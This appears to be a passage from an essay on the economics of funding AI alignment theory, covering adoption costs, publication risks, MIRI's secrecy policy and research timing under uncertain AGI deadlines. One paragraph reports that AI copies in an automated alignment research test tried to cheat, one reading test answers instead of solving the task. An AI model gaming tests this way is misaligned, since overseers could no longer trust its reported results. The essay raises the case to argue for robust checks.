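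Debate and superposition fit this explanation less well, because researchers inside companies developed them first and outsiders followed. In 2018 there was little outside theory of scalable oversight to absorb. Rosenberg's account allows for companies contributing research, since a firm has to contribute to a community to learn from it, but a company that mainly wanted to learn would not normally start the field.

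The rival explanation is that founders and staff care about safety. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and people who believe AI could cause a catastrophe will study alignment whether or not it pays. This explains the early papers better. It also explains why OpenAI's team broke up when its two leaders left, although a company that wanted only their expertise might also have failed to replace them.

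Meta and xAI also need to follow outside research, but they have published much less alignment theory than Anthropic, whose founders have made safety central to the company. This suggests that companies employ theorists out of concern about safety rather than to use outside research, but it is only weak evidence because a developer can adopt finished methods without employing theorists.

The recent growth in outside funding will provide a better test. If companies employ theorists to learn from outside research, they should hire more of them as the Alignment Project and Resolution produce more results, especially in the subjects where those results appear. Hiring should depend more on who runs the company and less on what outsiders publish if the motive is concern. It would also help to know whether, when budgets are tight, companies keep theorists whose work is unlikely to lead to a product.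 At present, concern seems to better explain how the teams began, while usefulness seems to better explain what they worked on later.

Neither explanation implies that companies will fund as much theory as society needs. The company in the worked example would have chosen the same budget even if its research had also prevented $500 million of harm to people who were not its customers. Leahy and Neary found that the gap between private and social returns is smaller when research is hard to absorb, because rivals gain less from it. But Aghion and Jaravel (2015) point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that a gap remains.

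Companies may also neglect the subjects they know least about. Cohen and Levinthal noted that a company needs some knowledge of a field before it can judge whether the field is worth learning. Several established calculator makers left the business when electronics replaced electromechanical parts. An AI company with nobody who understands agent foundations could miss an important result in the same way. Large firms may be cutting back on this kind of knowledge, since Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found that they appear to value patents but not the scientific skills behind them.

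### What funders can do

Outside theory is worth more when developers have people who can read it. Suppose a funder has paid for twenty results, each worth $10 million to each of three developers that could use it fully. One developer has a strong theory group and gets half of that value, another gets 10 percent, and the third has no theorists and gets nothing. Each result is then worth $6 million to the three developers together. If the second developer hired enough theorists to raise its share to 30 percent, the twenty results would be worth another $40 million, almost as much as seven more results at $6 million each.

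Funders have little reason to pay the salaries of theorists at rich companies, but they can make results easier for those companies to absorb. They can pay for clear explanations, working code and tests on open-weight models, or for visits that let outside theorists work alongside a developer's staff. A single contact at the company may not be enough. Cohen and Levinthal argued that the colleagues who receive information from such a contact also need some background in the subject.

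Cohen and Levinthal observed that firms get little from a joint research programme unless they also invest in their own staff, and that basic research programmes often come under pressure to pursue short-term goals. So AISI could ask each company that backs the Alignment Project to name the staff who will follow the research and to report which results they tried.

Publishing more papers may not be enough to persuade a company to hire its first theorist. Aghion and Jaravel, writing mainly about countries that lag behind in technology, warned that where absorptive capacity is very low, more outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to build that capacity. Companies have few people who could use a result in agent foundations, so a funder may have to support people who can use the results as well as those who produce them, probably in universities and public institutes.

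## What happens after a result is published: adoption by every developer and gains in capability

Nelson and Arrow assumed that once researchers publish a result, other people will use it and benefit. This may not hold for alignment theory. A developer can read about a safety method and not use it in its models, and a finding meant to make AI safer can help developers build more powerful systems.

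### Best effort and weakest effort

Economists traditionally measured the supply of a public good by adding up everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods depend only on the smallest contribution or only on the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three cases with a city's defences. If a wall's strength depends on all the work put into it, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, the city's safety depends on the builder who did the least. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its safety depends on the builder who did the most.

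The table shows what happens when three builders contribute 2, 5 and 9 days of work.

| Rule | Formula | Total | If the 2 rises to 3 | If the 9 rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Discovery is a best-shot good because one correct proof is enough for everyone, but adoption can be a weakest-link good because a single developer's unsafe system could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone.

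Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall further short of the ideal under the best-shot rule than under the sum rule, because everyone can leave the work to someone else. The shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who contributes less than the others pulls the total down to their own level and so cannot rely on other people's work. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* confirmed this ordering in experiments where participants chose in turn.

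That would help the adoption of safety methods, but it depends on the contributors being alike. Varian found that identical contributors choose the level that is best for the group. When they differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include a member with little to gain relative to its costs. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a method too expensive, the chance that at least one refuses it is 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten.

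### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term alignment tax for what a developer gives up to make an AI system aligned, including money, computing, time and performance. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning its system and might as well do it. With the maximum tax, an aligned system is useless, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none.

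Existing methods fall at different points in this range. Training chatbots with human feedback cost little and made them more popular, so it hardly counted as a tax. In Xavier Leroy's 2009 tests, programs compiled with the verified compiler CompCert ran about 12 percent slower than those from a leading unverified compiler at a common optimization setting. DeepMind's provably robust image classifiers misclassified many more ordinary images than unverified ones did.

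The tax can stop developers from adopting a good method. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, are each building a system that will cause a disaster unless they apply a published method. The disaster would cost society $2 billion, of which each developer would bear $100 million. Applying the method would cost A $20 million, B $40 million and C $150 million, because C built its system differently. Society would gain a great deal if all three applied the method, at a total cost of $210 million.

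C will not spend $150 million to avoid losing $100 million. Since C's system will then cause the disaster anyway, A and B would gain nothing by paying to use the method, so they leave it out too. Whoever funded the discovery has made safety possible, but the discovery won't reduce the risk until developers adopt the method.

Suppose a funder is choosing what research to support next. Theory that halved the cost for A and B would change nothing, because C would still refuse to use the method. Theory that cut C's cost to $90 million would make the method worth applying for all three, and society would avoid a $2 billion loss for $150 million. The second project could be much less impressive as mathematics, such as a proof that a cheap approximate check catches the same faults as an expensive one.

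Even then, a developer will apply the method only if it expects the others to do the same. If A thinks C will hold out, A saves its money, so a situation where nobody acts can persist. Varian showed that this problem disappears if developers act in turn and can see one another's choices. A can apply the method first, knowing that B and C will then find it worthwhile to follow.

Christiano distinguished between reducing the tax and getting people to pay it. In the example, a government could give C $60 million or require all three to apply the method. A subsidy is quicker than developing a cheaper method if the theory does not yet exist, but the government would have to pay again for each new developer with high costs, whereas anyone can reuse a cheaper method. Liability can leave some developers with no reason to apply the method. If C had to compensate A in full for any disaster, for example,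 A would lose nothing from one. Varian therefore favoured a rule under which a court sets a standard of care and only firms that fall below it pay damages.

Adoption is not always a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described intermediate cases in which every contribution counts but smaller ones count for more. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) also treats the weakest link as the extreme case of a "weaker link". For AI, how close adoption comes to that extreme depends largely on how dangerous a system is without the method. The next table gives the chance of avoiding a disaster altogether, assuming that the three risks are independent and that the method removes a developer's risk completely.

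| Developers using the method | Each untreated system has a 90% chance of causing a disaster | Each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 97.0% |
| One | 1% | 98.0% |
| Two | 10% | 99.0% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

When the danger is small, each developer that adopts the method adds about one percentage point, much as under the sum rule, so a funder can do good by helping whichever developers are willing. When the danger is large, almost all the benefit comes from the last developer to adopt it. People who expect catastrophe by default, as MIRI's leaders do, therefore have the strongest reason to care about the alignment tax of the most reluctant developer.

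### How safety research improves AI systems

Researchers who learn why a network works can sometimes see how to build a better one. The best-documented case involves how language models use earlier text. The standard design, the transformer, uses a mechanism called attention to compare each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A rival design, the state space model, keeps a running summary of fixed size. This needs much less computation, but in 2022 such models were worse at language.

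Interpretability researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism inside transformers that they called an induction head. If a text mentions "Sally Jones" and later "Sally" again, the induction head finds the word that followed the first "Sally" and makes the model more likely to predict "Jones".

Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, turned this finding into a test for state space models. They showed the models strings of symbols and asked which symbol had followed a particular one earlier. Existing state space models often failed, so the group designed a layer, H3, that could store a symbol and match it against later ones. H3 solved the task, and language models that combined it with two layers of attention performed about as well as transformers of similar size. Dao and Albert Gu used a similar test for Mamba, a successor, in 2023. The next year AI21 Labs released a large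 language model that combined Mamba with attention.

Interpretability was one of several inputs, and it is hard to say how much it contributed. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about the H3 paper, recalled that the paper had helped start the argument over publishing but thought it should not change anyone's view much. Another commenter thought that almost all attempts to build extra structure into networks eventually lose to simpler designs with more computing power. The exceptions commenters listed, such as attention, are used in nearly every modern language model.

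Another example is the finding that transformers often direct a lot of attention to the first few words of a text, regardless of their meaning. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that a model reading a very long text broke down if it discarded its records of those words to save memory. Keeping the records of just the first four tokens (words or word fragments), along with those of the most recent text, let the model continue for millions of tokens. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, cites research of this kind to defend interpretability against the charge that it is useless, but the same evidence is a reason for caution for anyone worried about faster AI progress.

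### Whether to publish interpretability research

In the comments on the forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, alignment researchers debated at length whether to publish work that traces how networks compute their answers. The main argument for publishing was that very few people study interpretability while a great many work on making AI more capable, so a published finding should speed up interpretability by a larger proportion.

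As a hypothetical example, suppose that interpretability theory and dangerous AI are both ten years away, and that a paper makes 300 interpretability researchers 5 percent more productive and 30,000 other AI researchers 0.1 percent more productive. The paper adds the equivalent of 15 people to interpretability and 30 to other AI research. But interpretability theory arrives almost six months sooner, and dangerous AI only about four days sooner. If the paper made both groups 5 percent more productive, interpretability theory and dangerous AI would still arrive at the same time.

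One commenter thought alignment and capability were likely to gain equally. The commenter argued that current methods are harmless because they reveal so little, and that if a method explained a network well enough to help with alignment, engineers could also use it to improve the network. The commenter also doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help alignment more. If this is right, the average finding doesn't change relative progress much, and publishing it mainly leaves less time for other work, such as writing laws.

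Supporters of openness replied that interpretability partly involves building tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, report problems and fix small faults. One of them said they would rather have capabilities six months further ahead and everyone able to look inside their models than have neither. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne added that academics will publish something anyway, and that it is better for them to publish interpretability work than research aimed purely at performance.

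Critics worried that if prestige comes from people who build AI, most of it will go to findings that help them build faster. Some also suspected that Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability research, supported the research partly for a competitive edge, although others thought its interpretability team chose its own projects.

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1940, when Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold their finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German scientists, misled partly by a measurement on impure graphite, relied on scarce heavy water. A commenter argued that secrecy makes sense when researchers know what a result can be used for, as Szilard did, but that withholding physics in general because it might someday help someone build a bomb would achieve almost nothing. That seems a sensible rule for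 interpretability too, though it offers little protection if the dangerous use only becomes clear years later.

### MIRI's secrecy policy

MIRI went much further than this rule. Its *2018 Update* (2018), published under the name of executive director Nate Soares, announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results inside the organisation unless they had a specific reason to release them, usually an expected benefit to safety.

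Soares used two examples to explain the risk of publishing. Computers round numbers off, so an ordinary calculation can be slightly wrong. Interval arithmetic instead returns two limits, and the answer is certain to lie between them. For the square root of a number between 2 and 3, it might return 1.41 and 1.74. This is slower than ordinary arithmetic, so publishing it could not speed up AI. Probability theory, by contrast, cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that can. Soares thought that MIRI's ideas might resemble either, and that nobody could tell which for years.

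Soares had other reasons too. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. He also doubted that outsiders were missing much, because few of them had found a use for logical induction. He admitted that publishing would be less dangerous if powerful AI were close, since a theoretical insight would then have little time to influence it, but he did not want a policy that was safe only in that case.

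MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money, get useful criticism and help researchers elsewhere. Recruitment held up fairly well. MIRI (2019) reported eight more research staff after two years, against a target of about ten, with a ninth due to start soon. Donors also kept giving. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2.65 million that year, and a larger one followed in 2020. MIRI might have done better if donors and recruits could have seen the work.

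MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that its main secret project had failed. Soares wrote there that he could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or mistakes in the underlying theory. Progress had been slow, although MIRI had expected secrecy to speed it up. Open research might also have failed, so the outcome does not show whether the secrecy policy was a mistake. But secrecy had a drawback that MIRI had not listed. Knowledge of what doesn't work is also non-rival, and other researchers cannot avoid a dead end they have never heard of.

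MIRI released some theory during this period, including Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when every hypothesis under consideration may be false. The policy therefore allowed exceptions, as Soares had intended.

### When the spillover is harmful

The case for subsidising research depends on its benefits to people who did not pay for it, but capability gains can reverse that case. Suppose a company spends $10 million studying how networks store information and earns $12 million from the findings, a profit of $2 million. Publishing the findings is worth another $8 million to safety researchers elsewhere, but rivals also use them to build powerful systems sooner, which exposes the public to extra risk. If the cost of that risk is H million dollars, society's net gain is 12 + 8 − H − 10 = 10 − H million dollars.

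If H is 5, society gains $5 million, more than the company does, and the usual argument for a subsidy applies. If H is 9, society gains only $1 million, less than the company does, so the company already has more reason to do the research than society would want. If H is 15, society loses $5 million, but the company will go ahead anyway because it doesn't bear the harm. A subsidy would then encourage more harmful research.

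The funder can pay for research without publishing it openly. If the findings are kept secret, society's net gain is the company's $2 million, whatever the value of H. Researchers could also share the findings only with groups that promise not to use them to build stronger models. If this preserved half of the benefit to safety researchers and prevented the harm, the net gain would be $6 million, and open publication would be better only if H were below 4. The promise would be difficult to enforce, since an idea is hard to take back once someone has learned it.

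None of the earlier estimates of social returns subtracts H or any similar cost. Jones and Summers, for example, counted all the economic growth that follows from research as a benefit. People who expect faster AI progress to bring better medicines and higher incomes at little risk should also count capability gains as a benefit, which for them strengthens the case for a subsidy, while people who share MIRI's view of the danger should count those gains as a large loss. Disagreement about the value of alignment theory is therefore partly disagreement about AI itself, and economic data on past research cannot resolve it.

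### The risk in each strand

Interpretability theory carries the greatest near-term risk of capability gains, because it studies the networks that companies are already trying to improve. The H3 architecture built on the first descriptions of induction heads and appeared about a year after them.

Most formal verification methods resemble interval arithmetic in that they add a guarantee and often slow the system down, so they seem less likely to make AI more capable. The exception is software that checks proofs. A developer can train a model to write proofs and reward it whenever the checker accepts one, without paying people to mark its work. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and in 2024 it helped the company reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A better proof checker or a larger library of checked mathematics could therefore make AI better at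 reasoning, even if that was not the aim.

Agent foundations has the weakest record of capability gains. No developer trains its models with logical induction, although Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that MIRI tried hard to make sure the result was not dangerous before publishing it. The remaining worry is that a deep theory of agency would one day advance AI as probability theory advanced machine learning. That possibility is too vague to justify keeping most individual theorems secret, but it would matter more if the field began to succeed.

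### Whether others would make the same findings

The usual reply to worries about capability gains is that somebody else would soon have made the same discovery. If so, a researcher who publishes it is responsible only for how much sooner it came. Suppose the harm, H, is $15 million, spread evenly over five years. If rivals would have made the discovery within a year, publication causes at most $3 million of that harm.

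The reply also reduces the benefit of publishing. If safety researchers would also have made the discovery within a year, publication brings them only $1.6 million of the $8 million benefit, which is still less than the harm. The reply changes the decision only if the harmful use is easier to find than the beneficial one. If safety researchers would have needed four years because there are few of them, publication brings them $6.4 million, which is more than the harm.

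The two cases from language modelling give the reply some support. Xiao's group studied attention to make models faster, without any help from safety research. Fu and Dao's group did use Anthropic's findings, but one of their two tests of memory came from a 2016 paper unrelated to safety. Thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for such improvements, and they would probably have found these without interpretability theorists. The reply is much less certain in agent foundations, where so few people work that it may take many years for anyone else to discover the same result.

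## Funding theory against an uncertain deadline: the option value of early research

A funder can pay for the first part of a research programme, look at the results and then choose whether to pay for the rest. Economists call this a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to make a larger investment later. The option can make a small early payment worthwhile even when the whole programme looks like a bad investment. Alignment theory is a more complicated case because powerful AI systems may arrive before the theory is ready, and a late result would not affect them.

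### Paying in stages

The idea of option value comes from financial options. Suppose Sally pays $2 for the right to buy a share next year for $50. If the share then costs $60, she buys it for $50 and gains $8 after the cost of the option. If it costs $40, or even $4, she doesn't use the option and loses only her $2. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applied this reasoning to companies' spending on equipment, staff and new products.

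Research can have option value too. Suppose $1 million pays for preliminary work with a 20 percent chance of showing that a programme is promising. If it is promising, another $10 million buys a 50 percent chance of a result worth $100 million to society. If it isn't, the programme will produce nothing.

A funder who commits the whole $11 million at once has a 10 percent chance of success and an expected payoff of $10 million, so the funder loses $1 million on average. A funder who pays in stages spends $1 million on preliminary work, then spends the other $10 million only in the one case in five where the expected payoff is $50 million. The $40 million gain in that case is worth $8 million on average, or $7 million after subtracting the first $1 million. The whole difference comes from not spending $10 million on programmes that the preliminary work has shown to be hopeless.

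The funder must be willing to stop a programme, which is hard once people have jobs in it. MIRI did stop one, the secret research programme it had begun in 2017.

### When waiting pays

Much of real options theory is about the value of waiting. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, gives an example. An investment costs $3 today and will certainly pay $3.20. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing today gains 20 cents. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, gives an even chance of gaining $1.20, or 60 cents on average. Waiting is therefore better, even though investing today is profitable. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), found that under reasonable assumptions it can be better to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

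Waiting helps in this example because the cost changes whether or not the company invests. Pindyck contrasted this with uncertainty about how difficult a project is, which a company can resolve only by working on it. Suppose a project will pay $2.80 when finished. Its first phase costs $1, and there is an even chance that it will also need a second phase costing $4. The expected cost is $3, so the project looks like it would lose 20 cents on average. But the company can abandon the project if it turns out to need the second phase. The company then spends $1 for an even chance of $2.80, an expected gain of 40 cents. Waiting has no value here because the company would learn nothing while it waited.

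Theoretical research is mostly like the second project, because the only way to find out how hard a theorem is to prove is to work on it. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, suggest that the difference between the two projects could explain why research spending falls much less in recessions than spending on equipment and buildings. Uncertainty makes companies delay buildings they cannot easily resell, but it also gives them a reason to experiment.

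### Adding a deadline

In Pindyck's examples, an investor who waits can still invest next year, but the opportunity to fund alignment theory may expire. The deadline is the unknown date after which a result comes too late to affect the AI systems it was meant for.

A simple model assumes that the theory and the deadline each arrive at a constant rate, so that the chance of arrival in the next month is the same however long people have already waited. If the yearly rates are m for the theory and d for the deadline, the theory finishes first with probability

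m ÷ (m + d)

Suppose the second stage of the programme takes ten years on average, so m is 0.1, and there is an even chance that the deadline comes within two years. The rate d is then 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by 2, or about 0.35. The theory finishes before the deadline with probability 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.35), or about 22 percent. If there is instead an even chance that the deadline comes within 24 years, d is about 0.029 and the probability is 78 percent.

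The table multiplies the $100 million payoff by these probabilities. The third column is for a funder who pays the whole $10 million when the second stage begins. The last column is for one who pays $1 million a year until the theory is finished or the deadline arrives.

| Median deadline | Chance that theory finishes first | Value if the funder pays $10m up front | Value if the funder pays yearly |
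|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | −$1.0m | about zero |
| 2 years | 22% | −$0.8m | +$0.8m |
| 24 years | 78% | +$4.8m | +$5.2m |
| No deadline | 100% | +$7.0m | +$7.0m |

If the median time to the deadline is one year, a funder who pays up front would not begin the second stage even after good preliminary results, and so should not pay for the preliminary work either. That funder breaks even at a median of about three years. Paying yearly is better because the funder spends less when the deadline comes early, but only if the funder can tell that the deadline has passed.

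Assuming a constant rate of success favours theory when the deadline is near, because it allows a ten-year programme to succeed in its first month. If the second stage took exactly ten years, its chance of beating a deadline with a two-year median would be 3 percent rather than 22 percent. With a 24-year median, its chance would be 75 percent, close to the constant-rate figure.

Delay also reduces the chance of success more when the deadline is close. If the median deadline is two years away, a funder who waits two years has an even chance of being too late, so the chance of success falls from 22 to 11 percent. If the median is 24 years, the same delay lowers it only from 78 to 73 percent. The deadline therefore has the same effect as adding to the annual discount rate in the firm's test, by about 35 percentage points with the two-year median and 3 with the 24-year median.

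### What forecasters expect

The figure of 24 years comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. The institute defined AGI demandingly, as an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80 percent likely, so the median without that assumption would be later. The institute thinks recent test results show that the median expert is underestimating progress.

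People who follow the AI companies closely tend to expect much earlier dates. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg recently raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent.

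Such forecasts can change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless progress was deliberately and substantially slowed.

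They changed their minds after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind them, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

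Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the short forecasts, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark and that AI does much worse on the messy work inside companies. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than implied by forecasts like the AI Futures Project's original scenario, *AI 2027*. Naam used little data from Anthropic and METR studied only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they examined. The disagreement is large enough that a funder would be unwise to plan for a single date.

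These forecasts predict events other than the deadline for alignment theory. An automated coder could arrive years before AI systems become too powerful for new theory to help. But a company needs time to turn a theorem into a change in how it trains its models, so the last useful date for a theorem could be a year or more before the system it was meant for. A funder who puts one of these dates into the formula therefore needs to estimate how long before or after the event the deadline falls.

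### Work that extra people cannot speed up

A funder who expects little time cannot always make up for it with more money, because some projects have a maximum speed. Majd and Pindyck called this "time to build" in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*. A company can spend money on such a project only so fast, and earns nothing until the project is complete. Much theoretical work is similar because one step depends on another. For example, researchers cannot prove that an AI system will accept correction until they have a definition of accepting correction.

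Suppose the funder doubles the size of the team in the second stage, with a median deadline of two years. If the larger team works twice as fast, the total cost stays the same because the work takes half the time. The chance of finishing before the deadline rises from 22 to 37 percent, and the second stage of a promising programme becomes worth $8.3 million instead of $1.2 million. If most of the work has to happen in sequence and the larger team is only 20 percent faster, the chance rises to only 26 percent, the expected cost rises to $16.7 million, and the second stage loses $3.8 million.

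Extra money does more good when it funds several lines of research at once, as Arrow favored in the early stages of a field.

The deadline strengthens Arrow's case. Suppose ten teams have different ideas for solving one problem. Each idea needs a year of preliminary work costing $1 million, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of looking promising. Without a deadline, the funder should try them one at a time and stop at the first promising one to save money. With a deadline, the funder may run out of time before reaching a promising idea. If the median deadline is two years away, trying the ideas one at a time has a 32 percent chance of finding a promising one in time, while trying all ten at once has a 63 percent chance. If the median is 24 years away, the chances are 80 and 87 percent, and trying the ideas one at a time costs less than half as much on average.

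This works only if the ten ideas rest on different assumptions. If they all assume that a future AI system will have a fixed goal, and that turns out to be false, they will all fail.

### Planning for more than one date

A funder who thinks that medians of 2 and 24 years are equally likely would overvalue the programme by planning for the average, 13 years. If the funder pays up front, the programme is worth $3.5 million at a median of 13 years, but its values at 2 and 24 years, −$0.8 million and $4.8 million, average only $2 million. The average is lower because the extra years in the long case add less to the chance of success than the missing years in the short case take away.

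In this example, the programme is still worth funding, but only because the deadline might be distant. Shorter projects depend less on when the deadline falls. If the second stage took one year on average instead of ten, it would finish before the deadline 74 percent of the time with a median deadline of two years and 97 percent of the time with a median of 24 years. A mixed portfolio could therefore fund some quick work on existing models and some slower theory that will be useful if the deadline is distant.

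Mowshowitz recommends something similar in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks a good plan has to work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50 percent. He also says he has seen no plan that would make a good outcome likely if companies built superintelligence in 2027.

People can also try to delay the deadline. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. If a slowdown moved the median deadline from two years to four, theory's chance of finishing before the deadline would rise from 22 to 37 percent, and the programme paid for up front would go from losing $0.8 million to gaining $0.7 million. Because a slowdown would raise the value of every slow theoretical programme, even a funder interested only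 in theory has some reason to support a slowdown. MIRI's leaders took this reasoning much further when they put policy ahead of research.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems are learning to do research, so the cost of theory may fall whether or not anyone funds it now. This gives funders a reason to wait, as in Pindyck's example of an investment whose cost might fall from $3 to $2.

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic reported a test in which several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a strong model learns from a weaker one. OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied the same problem. Each method's score was the share of the gap it recovered between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability. Human researchers reached 23 percent in a week. The copies reached 97 percent after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

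The result is impressive, but the problem suited the copies because a program could score every attempt. Their best method recovered only about half of the gap on coding tasks they had not worked on, and it brought no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some copies also looked for ways to cheat. One found that it could run code against tests and read off the right answers, instead of learning from the weak teacher as intended.

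Computers can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers) he had produced with Claude. According to Inc. Russia, it contains more than 17 million lines of Lean. Within a week, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed a series of independent technical checks, and the main ones succeeded. Mathematicians still have to understand the argument, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not yet accepted it.

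AI agents have done worse when no one could state in advance what a good answer would look like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested this with questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and the models have improved since. Together with Anthropic's experiment, they suggest that AI agents currently do research best when people have already supplied an exact problem and a reliable way to check the answer.

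### Whether to save the money

Suppose that in two years AI will be able to carry out the second stage for $1 million, in one year on average. A funder with a promising programme would then do better to wait, even with a median deadline of two years. Waiting would be worth about $18 million, compared with $1.2 million for starting now, because the cheaper and faster research outweighs the even chance that the deadline arrives during the wait.

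This calculation wrongly treats the arrival of cheap theory and the deadline as unrelated. An AI system that can do excellent alignment theory can probably also help build its own successors, and the superhuman AI researcher that forecasters describe comes close to having both abilities. If cheap theory arrives only a few months before the deadline, there may be little time to use it. Money held back until then also cannot replace the years that people could have spent deciding which questions to ask.

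The next table separates those two kinds of work. It assumes that people need three years to state a problem exactly and agree on how to check an answer, and another seven to solve it. It also assumes that from the third year on, AI can solve such problems in six months, but only after people have stated them.

| Plan | Years until the answer | Chance of beating a 2-year median deadline | Chance of beating a 24-year median deadline |
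|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything, starting now | 10 | 3% | 75% |
| Save the money, then begin stating the problem in year three | 6.5 | 11% | 83% |
| State the problem now and let AI solve it | 3.5 | 30% | 90% |

Stating the problem now is the best choice under either deadline, but most of its advantage would disappear if AI could also state the problem well. If AI did that in six months, a funder who had saved the money would have an answer after four years and a 25 percent chance of beating the shorter deadline. The two cases that Kirgis and colleagues studied are weak evidence that AI cannot do this yet, and such evidence will probably go out of date.

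Another reason to prepare the checks early is that faster theoretical research creates a new obstacle, which Inc. Russia notes is the growing number of results that scientists have to verify and interpret. An AI system that cheats on a badly designed test would add to this backlog. If companies use AI for alignment research because they do not yet trust it, they need checks that work even if the AI is untrustworthy.

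Each strand needs different preparation. In interpretability theory, researchers can build more networks whose true features they chose, like the toy models of superposition, and test whether a method finds those features. In formal verification, AI already writes proofs about ordinary software, so the scarce work is deciding what to prove. Agent foundations is the hardest case, because a theorem about an idealised agent may be correct and still rest on the wrong definition of an agent, which no proof checker can detect. Work on definitions therefore seems the best use of money for agent foundations now, even if the funder saves most of its budget for computing and later proofs.

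### Nelson's objection

All these examples depend on probabilities that nobody really knows. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds. Nelson described research as subject to Knightian uncertainty, and thought that economists too often treated such uncertainty as if the odds were known.

One of Nelson's examples was the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor device that worked as an amplifier, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley concluded that the existing theory was incomplete, and his work on a better one led to a Nobel Prize. A funder paying in stages has to decide in advance what will count as promising. If Bell Laboratories had defined success as confirming the team's prediction, the result could have looked like a failure. Staged funding therefore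 needs reviewers who can recognise the value of an unexpected result, because fixed milestones may lead a funder to cancel the best projects.

Nelson and his colleague Sidney Winter came to see technical progress as a kind of evolution. Many efforts compete, people disagree about which is best, and the winners become clear only afterwards. Later efforts build on the successes and failures of earlier ones. This view supports trying many lines of research and publishing the failures, neither of which requires a forecast.

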